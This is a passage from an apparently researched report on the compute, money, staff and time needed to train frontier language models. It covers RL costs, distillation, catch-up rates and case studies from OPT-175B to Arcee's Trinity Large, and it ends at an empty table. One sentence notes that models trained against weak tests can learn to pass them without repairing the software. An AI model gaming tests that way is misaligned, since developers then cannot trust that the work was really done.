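Chips are also less busy during reinforcement learning. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them, unless it is working on many attempts at once. Chips may also have to wait for the longest attempts to finish or for a program to check the answers. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix, so these figures are rough. Even so, low utilisation raises the cost substantially. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP cost $16 million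 at 35% utilisation and $56 million at 10%.

Published figures for this stage are rare. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives one for MiniMax-M1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The model's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, or about 258,000 chip-hours, and cost $0.53 million. It used about 50 times as many chip-hours as all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training half a year earlier.

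This stage also takes more trial and error. *Olmo 3* (2025) is the report on a model whose developers publish nearly everything. It explains that the theory of post-training is less developed, particularly for reinforcement learning, so the team had to run several experiments to find good settings for each new base model. Even for the simpler stage before it, where the model imitates good answers, the team tried four settings at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. A later stage should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The developers therefore reported elapsed time rather than a single dollar figure, and they warned that their schedule included no substantial new research ideas, which could have made it much longer.

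For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and used reinforcement learning on each one. It then trained a single model to match all the specialists. One released model can therefore involve several reinforcement learning runs.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until GPT-5 came out in August 2025, each main version of OpenAI's GPT used far more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

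The explanation is reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, which covers everything after it. Newer methods that train a model to reason at length before it answers then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI's rough estimate, based on limited data, is that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the saving varies with the test. In its example, a developer could match a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

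OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes it scaled up reinforcement learning on a smaller model instead because experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive, good practice problems take time to design, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors. This reduced the compute for the final run, but the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

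GPT-5 was typical of leading models. The largest training runs kept growing, but in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including OpenAI's o3, took less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That limit is 6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, about 22,000 H100s could do that in 90 days, compared with 184,000 for a run the size of Grok 4's. So a project could have matched the best models of early 2025 with far fewer chips than the largest runs used, if it knew how to do the reinforcement learning.

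Epoch AI didn't expect this to last. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon make up a large part of the total. After that, tripling it would mean nearly tripling total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted that OpenAI would train GPT-6 on more compute than GPT-5, and probably on more than GPT-4.5.

Outsiders can't check the prediction because the developers of closed 2026 models don't publish their training compute. Training one of the best current models probably takes more than the 10^25 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the largest runs have grown as fast since Grok 4 as they did before it, it could take about 250 times as much.

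## The experiments before the final run, and what copying saves

A developer runs many trials before it trains the model it will release, and it pays for the chips in all of them. Denain and Wu estimated how much three companies spent on research compute, and what share of it went to the final training runs of released models:

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
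| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (a Chinese developer, also called Zhipu AI) | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

By these figures, research compute as a whole costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, research compute for DeepSeek-V3 cost $25 million to $58 million, compared with $5.576 million for the final run.

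### Where the figures come from

MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to tell investors what they spent on compute. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP in each final run and convert it into dollars. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model months before it comes out.

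OpenAI's figures are less direct, because Epoch AI took them from press reports on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Three years would make the total $6 billion and the share for final runs 8%, so the assumption makes little difference. Most of the money for final runs went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost by assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million.

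MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, since the company disclosed only what it paid outside providers, not the cost of its own hardware.

The shares are also in dollars, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between trials. If OpenAI's experiments had half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would make up about 18% of the FLOP. They would make up more than half only if the experiments had about a ninth of the final runs' utilisation or less, which seems unlikely.

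Three companies is a small sample, and newer figures don't separate out the final runs. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

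### What the rest of the money buys

Some of the money for experiments goes to small trials, like the ones Meta used to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A thousand trials the size of Meta's largest would have used only about a quarter as much compute as the final run. Much of the money therefore probably goes to larger trials.

Developers need large trials because small ones can mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small trials can also miss ideas that work at large scale. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, an early and much smaller model, but it became very important for models the size of GPT-4.

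The rest pays for synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. Outsiders don't know how the money is split among these. But the $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training is about six times Epoch AI's estimate for the final runs of released models, so most of that money went to other things too.

### Repeating a known result

A team that only wants to repeat others' work can skip many of these trials. Papers on open models describe the architecture, the settings and the mixture of data. Developers of open models also publish the weights (the finished parameters), so a team can download a model and train it further without any pre-training. Even just learning that something works helps a team decide where to put its effort.

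Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two cases of copying. The first is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, using perhaps half the compute. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The second is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Several other laboratories had reasoning models within months, and DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. The article also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

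Copying still takes time and experiments. Using a copied method requires a new training run, which may last three months, while the leading laboratory keeps working. The published recipe may also not fit the new model, as the Olmo 3 team found with reinforcement learning. Leading laboratories also read other groups' papers and hire their researchers, so sharing ideas freely doesn't necessarily narrow their lead.

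MiniMax and Z.ai offer a rough test of whether copying removes most of the need for experiments. If it did, final runs should take up most of a follower's research compute, but they took less than a quarter at both companies. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, as one would expect of a company that copies. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's when Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

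The share is not a very good test of how much copying saves, because a company that copies may cut its experiments and its final runs by the same proportion, which would leave the share unchanged. Total spending differs far more. Z.ai spent about a twenty-third as much as OpenAI, and MiniMax about a thirty-fifth. Followers can evidently develop models for much less money, but their models were not necessarily as good, and some of the difference in spending is because they trained smaller models.

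### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. People also use the word for training on text the teacher generates, which anyone with paid access to the teacher can collect.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports an example of the strict kind. The team trained three small models on 1.7 trillion tokens, using the probabilities of a teacher model with 8 billion parameters that had itself learned from 15 trillion. The team puts the saving at 2 to 10 times, compared with the usual way of training small models. Going by the paper's cost table, training the three students and generating the teacher's predictions together took about an eighth as much compute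 as pre-training the teacher, which had to be done first.

Training on text can be cheaper still. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rule of six gives 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP for one pass through the examples. That is about 600 H100-hours at 35% utilisation, or $1,200 at $2 an hour. The trained model scored 72.6% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way.

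The gain also depends on the difficulty of the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small Llama model trained on written solutions from three commercial models. On simple mathematics problems, the model scored between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it trained on only questions and final answers. On a harder set, it scored between 12% and 16%, compared with 11%.

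Epoch AI judges that distillation makes the gap several times smaller for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute, but probably doesn't close it. It acknowledges that the evidence is patchy and consists largely of benchmark scores. A distilled model may do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. It also needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well over a wide range of tasks. The leading laboratories could also stop selling access to their best models, or sell it only to chosen customers.

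### How fast the cost of matching a model falls

Better methods, better data and copying all reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, and the difference matters a great deal to a small project. Without any reduction, matching Grok 4 with a 90-day run would take 184,000 H100s. A year later, it would take about 61,000 if the reduction were 3-fold, 31,000 if it were 6-fold, 11,500 if it were 16-fold and 3,100 if it were 60-fold.

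The lowest figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only improvements in pre-training, so their estimate leaves out recent gains from reinforcement learning.

A year later Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one ability score, C, for each model, and assumed that

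C = k × log F + b

Here F is the training compute, k is how much ability rises with log F, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same Llama generation, which share their methods and data, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. After a year of that improvement, a developer can reach the same ability, C, with log F lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6, this takes about one-sixth of the training compute.

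The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations give rates of 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly followers can reach a level that another developer has already reached. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast this record fell between 2023 and 2025. The record fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by a factor of about 60 in an average weighted by the author's own judgement.

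This method produces higher figures partly because it counts more kinds of progress. It includes gains from post-training, and it includes distilled models, which Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to leave out. It also omits some of the compute, since its figures generally cover only the model's own pre-training, not the teacher model's training or the long reasoning that newer models do before they answer. Newer models may also score better because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind.

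The results are noisy too. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the rates for single levels range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. Grok 3 was the starting point for one level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, by the available estimates. The difference probably reflects Grok 3's inefficiency rather than a week of progress in the field. But when the author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Taking other research into account, the author's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One critic in the comments thought the method unreliable, yet still predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold in the following year.

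For a project that wants to match an existing model, a rate of about 10 to 20 times a year seems a reasonable guess. A high rate would also explain how DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to its developer, came so close to the 2026 frontier with far less compute than Grok 4.

Epoch AI argues that much of this may come from better data rather than better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains in pre-training to a few changes that help more as training runs grow.

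### Public and secret knowledge

A project can use the catch-up rate to estimate how much compute it would need to match last year's best model. But no existing model is known to improve itself without people, so a perfect copy of a current one would probably fall short. The project would have to make up the difference with more compute or with methods it doesn't have.

Distillation can't supply those methods. If the largest run so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation could help a developer reach the same ability with less, but, as Epoch AI points out, it wouldn't let anyone exceed that ability with 10^25 FLOP. Catch-up rates are therefore a bad guide to how fast an AI system at the frontier could improve itself on a fixed number of chips. The estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues is more relevant to that question, but its range is too wide to settle much.

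Some of the missing methods may already exist inside the leading laboratories. Such secrets don't seem to last long, since researchers talk and change jobs, and other laboratories needed only months to produce reasoning models after o1. Small laboratories also invent methods. DeepSeek developed a form of attention (the part of a model that relates tokens to each other) that needs less memory, and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Still, Epoch AI notes that modern language models, their scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute for experiments. A project that waits for such methods to leak will usually be some months behind.

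Waiting doesn't help a project that needs a method nobody has found. The project has to search for the method itself, which takes the large experimental budget that copying was supposed to avoid. Some experiments only refine known methods, but outsiders can't tell how much of the spending goes to these. Altman may be right about how far present insights will go, but OpenAI evidently thought it still had a lot to find out, since it was on course to nearly double its spending on research compute in the year he wrote that.

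## The people a leading laboratory needs

Somebody has to build the cluster, write the code that spreads a model over it, prepare the data, plan the experiments and test the result. At a leading laboratory these are separate jobs, often with a team for each, while in a small project one person does several.

### What the staff do

The chips exchange results at every training step, so the network between them matters as much as the chips. The start-up Imbue built two networks for its cluster. A fast one carried the training data between chips, and a slower one let engineers reach each machine's basic settings. Without the slower one, they would have had to set up hundreds of machines by hand, with a USB drive and a keyboard. OpenAI is large enough to have both a core networking team and a separate team for "workload systems". According to the OpenAI Podcast episode *Why AI needs a new kind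 of supercomputer network*, part of the aim is to spare other staff from worrying about their computing jobs failing.

Other engineers write the distributed training code, which divides the model among the chips, saves checkpoints and restarts the run after a failure. These skills are not standard even among people who run supercomputers. Argonne National Laboratory's course *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches them, along with data preparation, to people who know such machines but may be new to language models. Specialists in low-level chip code write kernels, the short programs that do the arithmetic on each chip. Two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds, because a chip spends much of its time moving numbers in and out of memory.

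Data staff collect, filter and deduplicate the training text. Researchers run small experiments and extrapolate from them, as Meta did when it chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls such predictable scaling a large focus of the project.

For reinforcement learning, staff build environments, each consisting of a task, the tools the model may use and a program that grades the result. An environment for a programming task might include faulty software and a set of tests that the repaired version has to pass. If the tests are too weak, the model can learn to pass them without repairing the software, so somebody has to look for such loopholes.

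Evaluation staff measure whether a change has made the model better. Small tests can mislead them. When Meta compared its OPT-175B model with OpenAI's GPT-3, three of the tests had only 56, 104 and 277 questions, and the scores varied unpredictably with model size. Safety staff look for harmful behaviour and dangerous abilities, and train the model to refuse some requests. Other teams may have to redo work because of what they find. OPT-175B scored slightly worse than GPT-3 on a test of social stereotypes, and its developers thought the training data was probably the cause.

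### Meta's OPT-175B logbook

Meta trained OPT-175B between November 2021 and January 2022 to match GPT-3, which was then about a year and a half old. It also released the engineers' logbook, announced in Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. The run was small by present standards, using about a ninetieth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but few companies have published such a frank account of what went wrong.

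The OPT team had five engineers, about 1,000 chips and three months, according to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), notes on a talk by team member Susan Zhang. The engineers calculated that the run would take 33 days without interruptions, which left two months to prepare. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. Some early trials were useless because of a bug in the code that split calculations between chips. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a course chapter based on the team's logbook, recommends automatic tests on very small examples, which take seconds and can catch such mistakes before an expensive run.

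Another problem came from the team's use of FP16, a 16-bit number format in which very small numbers turn into zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the numbers by a scale factor, which it adjusts during training. In the OPT run, the model's prediction error repeatedly shot up, and the scale factor often crashed to zero at the same time. Another format, bfloat16, can store much smaller and larger numbers, and Teague's notes describe the failure to use it as an oversight. A specialist in low-level numerical code might have prevented weeks of trouble.

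The engineers usually recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, list other things they tried. A simpler training algorithm soon stopped making progress. Resetting the scale factor helped in some cases, and a newer version of Nvidia's Megatron training library made the run faster and more stable. The team had no formal procedure for choosing between remedies and mostly decided by debate. In a talk abstract circulated by Fu (2023) in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Zhang later explained that such experiments look haphazard because there isn't enough compute time to test every choice.

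Hardware failures also forced the staff to restart the run by hand at least 35 times over two months and to replace more than 100 servers. Each time they restarted it, they paused training, ran diagnostic tests, removed the faulty machines and resumed from a checkpoint. Two years later, when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16 times as many chips, software did most of this work.

*OPT-175B*, a technical note on the run, estimates that the chips did useful training 52% to 59% of the time, so 33 days of computing took 56 to 63 calendar days. At the logbook's figure of $2,500 an hour for idle machines, the 23 to 30 lost days cost about $1.4 million to $1.8 million, compared with $2 million for the training itself.

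Still, the five engineers produced a model that roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tests and did worse on three. They could take most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper and much of their data from existing collections, and they could build on Nvidia's library. So a very small team, even one with gaps in its skills, could copy a model from the previous year or two if it had the chips and could accept wasting nearly half of the chips' time.

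### Hundreds of people for GPT-4.5

In April 2025 OpenAI published a recorded conversation between Altman and three people who built GPT-4.5, including Alex Paino and the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made set of notes with quotations, summarizes it. The project began about two years before the conversation, when OpenAI knew a large new cluster was coming. The staff prepared for a year before the training run, partly with trial runs meant to expose problems early. For the last six to nine months before the launch, the people designing the model worked closely with those building the computer systems, so that the model would suit the cluster. The project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's resources.

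Much of this work was necessary because the run was larger than any before it. *GPT 4.5* quotes Tootoonchian as saying that OpenAI could not have trained the model on exactly the same software it used for GPT-4. The new software had to spread one run over several clusters and manage the model's state differently. New chips also failed often until the staff understood them better. OpenAI started the run with known problems unsolved, because solving them all first would have delayed it too long.

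One bug shows why such a project needs people who can work across the whole system. The run had several faults that seemed unrelated, and the team voted on the most likely cause. The explanation with the fewest votes was right. In the widely used PyTorch software, a basic function for adding up numbers failed in a rare case. One engineer found the faulty line, and correcting it fixed all the faults. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes these as silent errors, meaning that the program kept running but produced wrong results. A team that only knew how to restart crashed machines might never have found the cause.

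The conversation also included an estimate that a team as small as perhaps five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 using what OpenAI had since learned. OpenAI had needed a far larger team the first time, so the difference is a rough measure of how much labour goes into finding out how to do something.

By 2025 OpenAI already had the training code, and its engineers had made that code work at a larger scale for GPT-4.5. The data was ready, and the staff knew which settings worked and had already dealt with the common failures. Retraining GPT-4 would also be a small job for the newer clusters, so problems that appear only at the limits of the hardware would be less likely.

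But those five to ten people would be experienced OpenAI staff, using software and data that hundreds of colleagues had produced, and other people would keep the data centre running. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that any ten good programmers could train GPT-4 from scratch. The OPT team, which was about as small, is a better comparison for outsiders because it had only a published description of the model it was copying. It spent a month on false starts.

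GPT-4 was also two years old by then, and OpenAI still needed hundreds of people for GPT-4.5, its frontier model. If a self-improving AI requires only methods that a laboratory has already used, a small part of the laboratory's staff might be enough to train it. If it requires a larger training run or a new method, the GPT-4.5 figure is more relevant.

### Counting contributors

Reports on new models often list the models' contributors. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, used such lists to estimate labour costs. They assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full working week on the project, with a range from 5% to 80%. The table applies the 20% figure to three of the models. For Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues used different percentages for different kinds of contributor.

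| Model | People listed | Full-time equivalent at 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 25 | 5 |
| OPT-175B (2022) | 19 | 4 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 284 | 57 |
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | 941 | – |

Only the OPT-175B row can be checked, and its estimate of four is close to the five engineers in Zhang's talk. For GPT-4, the range of 5% to 80% gives 14 to 227 full-time people, so 57 is a very rough guess.

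The lists overcount the people a run needs, because they include many who helped briefly or worked on something other than training. Of the 941 names for Gemini, 428 are in a general category of contributors, and Cottier and colleagues assumed that each gave only about 1% of their time. Companies also differ in whom they list, so one that thanks everybody will seem to have a much larger team than one that lists only the main engineers.

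Author lists also leave people out. The 19 people listed for OPT-175B all worked for Meta, but the model ran on machines in Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia's programmers wrote part of the software, and other researchers had assembled most of the data. A company that did everything itself would have to employ people for all of this. Even a complete list would show only how many people the developer chose to use, which can be far more than the minimum.

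### What the staff cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated the staff cost of each project by multiplying the estimated number of full-time staff by their pay and the project's length. They assumed that one person typically costs $330,000 a year, within a range of $210,000 to $690,000. Most of that range comes from equity (shares in the company), which they estimated at $35,000 to $490,000. On these assumptions, researchers, engineers and their managers accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Without equity, their share was about a fifth to a third.

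The highest figure, for Gemini Ultra, is probably too high for frontier models in general. Google gets its own chips cheaply, which makes labour look expensive by comparison, and the long list of contributors may have inflated the estimate of staff time. But the calculation leaves out operations and data-centre workers.

Staff's share of the total has probably fallen since then. OpenAI's research compute was projected to cost $9 billion in 2025. If staff had still made up 29% of the total, they would have cost about $3.7 billion, enough to pay 11,000 people at $330,000 each. Cottier and colleagues spread the purchase price of chips over their useful life, which gives about half the cost that rental prices do. Halving the $9 billion to match still leaves about 5,600 people. OpenAI is unlikely to have had that many researchers, because shortly before it had put almost all its effort into GPT-4.5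 with "hundreds of people". Either compute now takes a larger share of the budget, or the average researcher costs several times as much as in 2024, or both.

Large runs also make it worth hiring specialists to make very small improvements. On a run the size of Grok 4's, raising utilisation from 35% to 36% would save about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour, enough to pay 67 engineers for a year at $330,000 each. The same improvement on DeepSeek-V3's final run would have saved about $155,000, or about half of one engineer's pay for a year. Leading laboratories may therefore have large teams partly because they spend so much on chips. A developer with a smaller run could leave many of these jobs undone and accept a slower run.

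### Why experienced people are scarce

The contributor lists for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra together contain 1,225 names, so well over a thousand people had probably worked on some part of a frontier model by the end of 2023. Far fewer of them would know how to complete a whole training run.

That experience is difficult to get anywhere else. Zhang said the hardest problems in the OPT run came with scale, and that many were hard to reproduce in smaller runs. Engineers learn to solve them mainly by working on large clusters, which only a few organisations own or rent. University students can learn the mathematics of training and practise on a few chips, but they won't see failures across a thousand machines. Published logbooks, courses like Argonne's and software that automatically restarts failed runs all help, but they are less useful for problems nobody has met before, such as the bug in GPT-4.5.

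The cost of chips also raises the pay a laboratory can justify for skilled staff. Renting 184,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in 90 days, costs $368,000 an hour at $2 each, which is more than Cottier and colleagues' figure for the typical annual cost of an engineer. Somebody who can reliably get a stalled run going a day sooner would save almost $9 million. A leading laboratory can therefore rationally pay such a person many times the 2024 rate, and a newcomer has to match that offer to hire them, even if its own cluster is too small to justify the salary.

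## How fast new and small teams have trained strong models

Although experienced staff are expensive, several newcomers have trained good models within two years of starting. Before training, each team had to hire people, find chips and settle on a design. Companies rarely publish reports on models that went badly, so successes are easier to find. Meta's Llama 4 and the Swiss model Apertus are two less successful projects with some public record.

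### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023, according to Fortune (2024). In about May 2024 the company began turning a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic now rents. By Musk's account, the first 100,000 H100s took 122 days, and the site opened around the start of September. R&D World reports that a second phase doubled the number of chips to about 200,000. The largest data centres usually take somewhat under two years from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. xAI was faster partly because it started with an existing building and used temporary generators.

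Junge's *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights* reports that pre-training of Grok 3 ended in early January 2025, so it took at most about four months on the new cluster. Musk said Grok 3 used ten times as much compute as Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. xAI released the model in mid-February, 19 months after the company was founded and nine or ten months after work on the data centre began.

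Grok 3 was at or near the frontier. According to Social Media Today, it beat Gemini 2 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on xAI's own tests of mathematics, science and coding. None of those four is a reasoning model like o1, and xAI could choose which results to show. But an early version of Grok 3 set a record on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. xAI released Grok 4 five months after Grok 3.

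xAI was new, but it was never short of money. It is now part of SpaceX, whose filing for its stock-market listing shows what the AI business costs. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts capital spending on AI data centres and chips at $12.7 billion in 2025. The AI division also lost $6.4 billion that year, and it accounted for another $7.72 billion of capital spending in the first three months of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The venture capitalist Tunguz notes that this division includes the social network X, so some of the loss has nothing to do with training models.

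### Meta and DeepSeek

Even a company with plenty of chips, money and experience can need a year to recover from one bad generation of models. Meta finished its own cluster of 100,000 H100s within a few months of xAI's, and it had already trained several generations of Llama, but its next models, Llama 4, disappointed. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning the largest of them, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed model. In 2025 Meta hired heavily for a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about a year after the first Llama 4 models.

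DeepSeek is about as old as xAI. A Chinese hedge fund set it up in 2023, and it released DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024. Its reasoning model R1 followed in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first released o1. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic. After allowing for lower prices in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

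A shortage of chips may have helped DeepSeek by encouraging it to try unusual methods that save compute. Epoch AI suggests that companies with little compute have more reason to take such risks, while a leading laboratory loses far more if an unusual method fails on a very large run. But Epoch AI doesn't expect companies with little compute to find new methods faster overall, partly because the leaders probably have the best researchers.

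### Three small teams

Arcee AI, an American start-up, spent its first two years mainly adapting other companies' models for customers. In July 2025 it released a small model of its own with 4.5 billion parameters, then set out to train one with 400 billion, Trinity Large, which it released six months later. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told the newsletter Interconnects that 13 people worked on it every day. The whole company had about 30 employees.

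Arcee says it spent $20 million on four models, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. VentureBeat gives the same figure as the cost of the 33-day training run. The spending was a large bet for a company that had raised just under $50 million, and Arcee nearly stopped taking on customers to concentrate on the work.

The team saved time by copying methods from published papers. It spent about two months choosing a design, and favoured methods that another laboratory had already used in a large model. For example, it adopted a training algorithm called Muon, partly because it had worked for the Chinese model Kimi. Muon lets a model learn more from the same amount of text than the usual algorithm does. The team decided against 8-bit arithmetic because the training run already included so much that it hadn't tried before.

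Arcee also had help. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 people from Arcee, seven from the start-up Prime Intellect, and a team from DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data. So more than 13 people made the model.

The first ten days of training Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts, went badly. After about a trillion tokens, the mechanism that divides work among the experts became unstable. The standard method raises or lowers each expert's chance of selection by a fixed amount at every step, so it keeps overshooting. The team made the adjustment smaller as the workload evened out and averaged it over several steps. They also made other changes, and the final run finished without any sudden jump in prediction error.

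The training run used its chips inefficiently. For 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the rule of six gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. The run used 2,048 Nvidia B300s for 33 days, or 1.6 million chip-hours. If a B300 is twice as fast as an H100, utilisation was only about 11%, compared with 35% for Llama 3.1 405B. Atkins acknowledged that the B300 was new and that much of the software didn't yet support it properly. A model that uses so few of its parameters for each token is also harder to run efficiently.

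Trinity Large was good but not at the frontier. Arcee reported that it scored in the mid-eighties on the AIME 2025 mathematics test and 75% on GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions. In another team's tests, GLM-4.5, an open model that Z.ai released in July 2025, scored 83% and 77%. Trinity Large was therefore roughly six months behind a leading open model when it appeared. Atkins had expected something like this, since a team that needs six months can't know which models it will be competing with at the end.

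The other team, Prime Intellect, skipped pre-training. It downloaded the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller Z.ai model, and did its own post-training (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The report has 22 authors. The work, including trial runs, took two months on 512 H200s, or about 750,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. The team first trained the model on reasoning examples, many of them from DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's own finished version of GLM-4.5-Air on all six tests and scored eight points higher on programming. The tests were Prime Intellect's, but the result suggests that a small team can do post-training about as well as the company that made the base model.

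Even this shortcut took considerable engineering. The program that generated the model's attempts and the program that trained on them used the same parameters but could assign different probabilities to the same text. If the team didn't correct for this, a training run could collapse after several days.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, pre-trained Olmo 3 from scratch. *Olmo 3* lists 67 authors, 30 of them as core contributors. The 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. After further training, it scored 78% on AIME 2025 and 58% on GPQA, compared with 71% and 67% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size. Qwen 3 was about eight months old by then, but Alibaba had trained it on six times as many tokens.

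The same report tests Apertus-70B, which took about five times as much compute to train as Olmo 3. Before post-training, Apertus scored 40% on a group of mathematics tests and 23% on coding, compared with 62% and 40% for Olmo 3. Apertus's developers also wanted it to handle many languages, which these tests hardly measure. A capable team can use more compute and still produce a much weaker model if its data and methods aren't as good.

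### Where the time goes

The run itself took from about a month to four months in these projects. The other stages vary much more:

| Stage | xAI, Grok 3 | Arcee, Trinity Large | Ai2, Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
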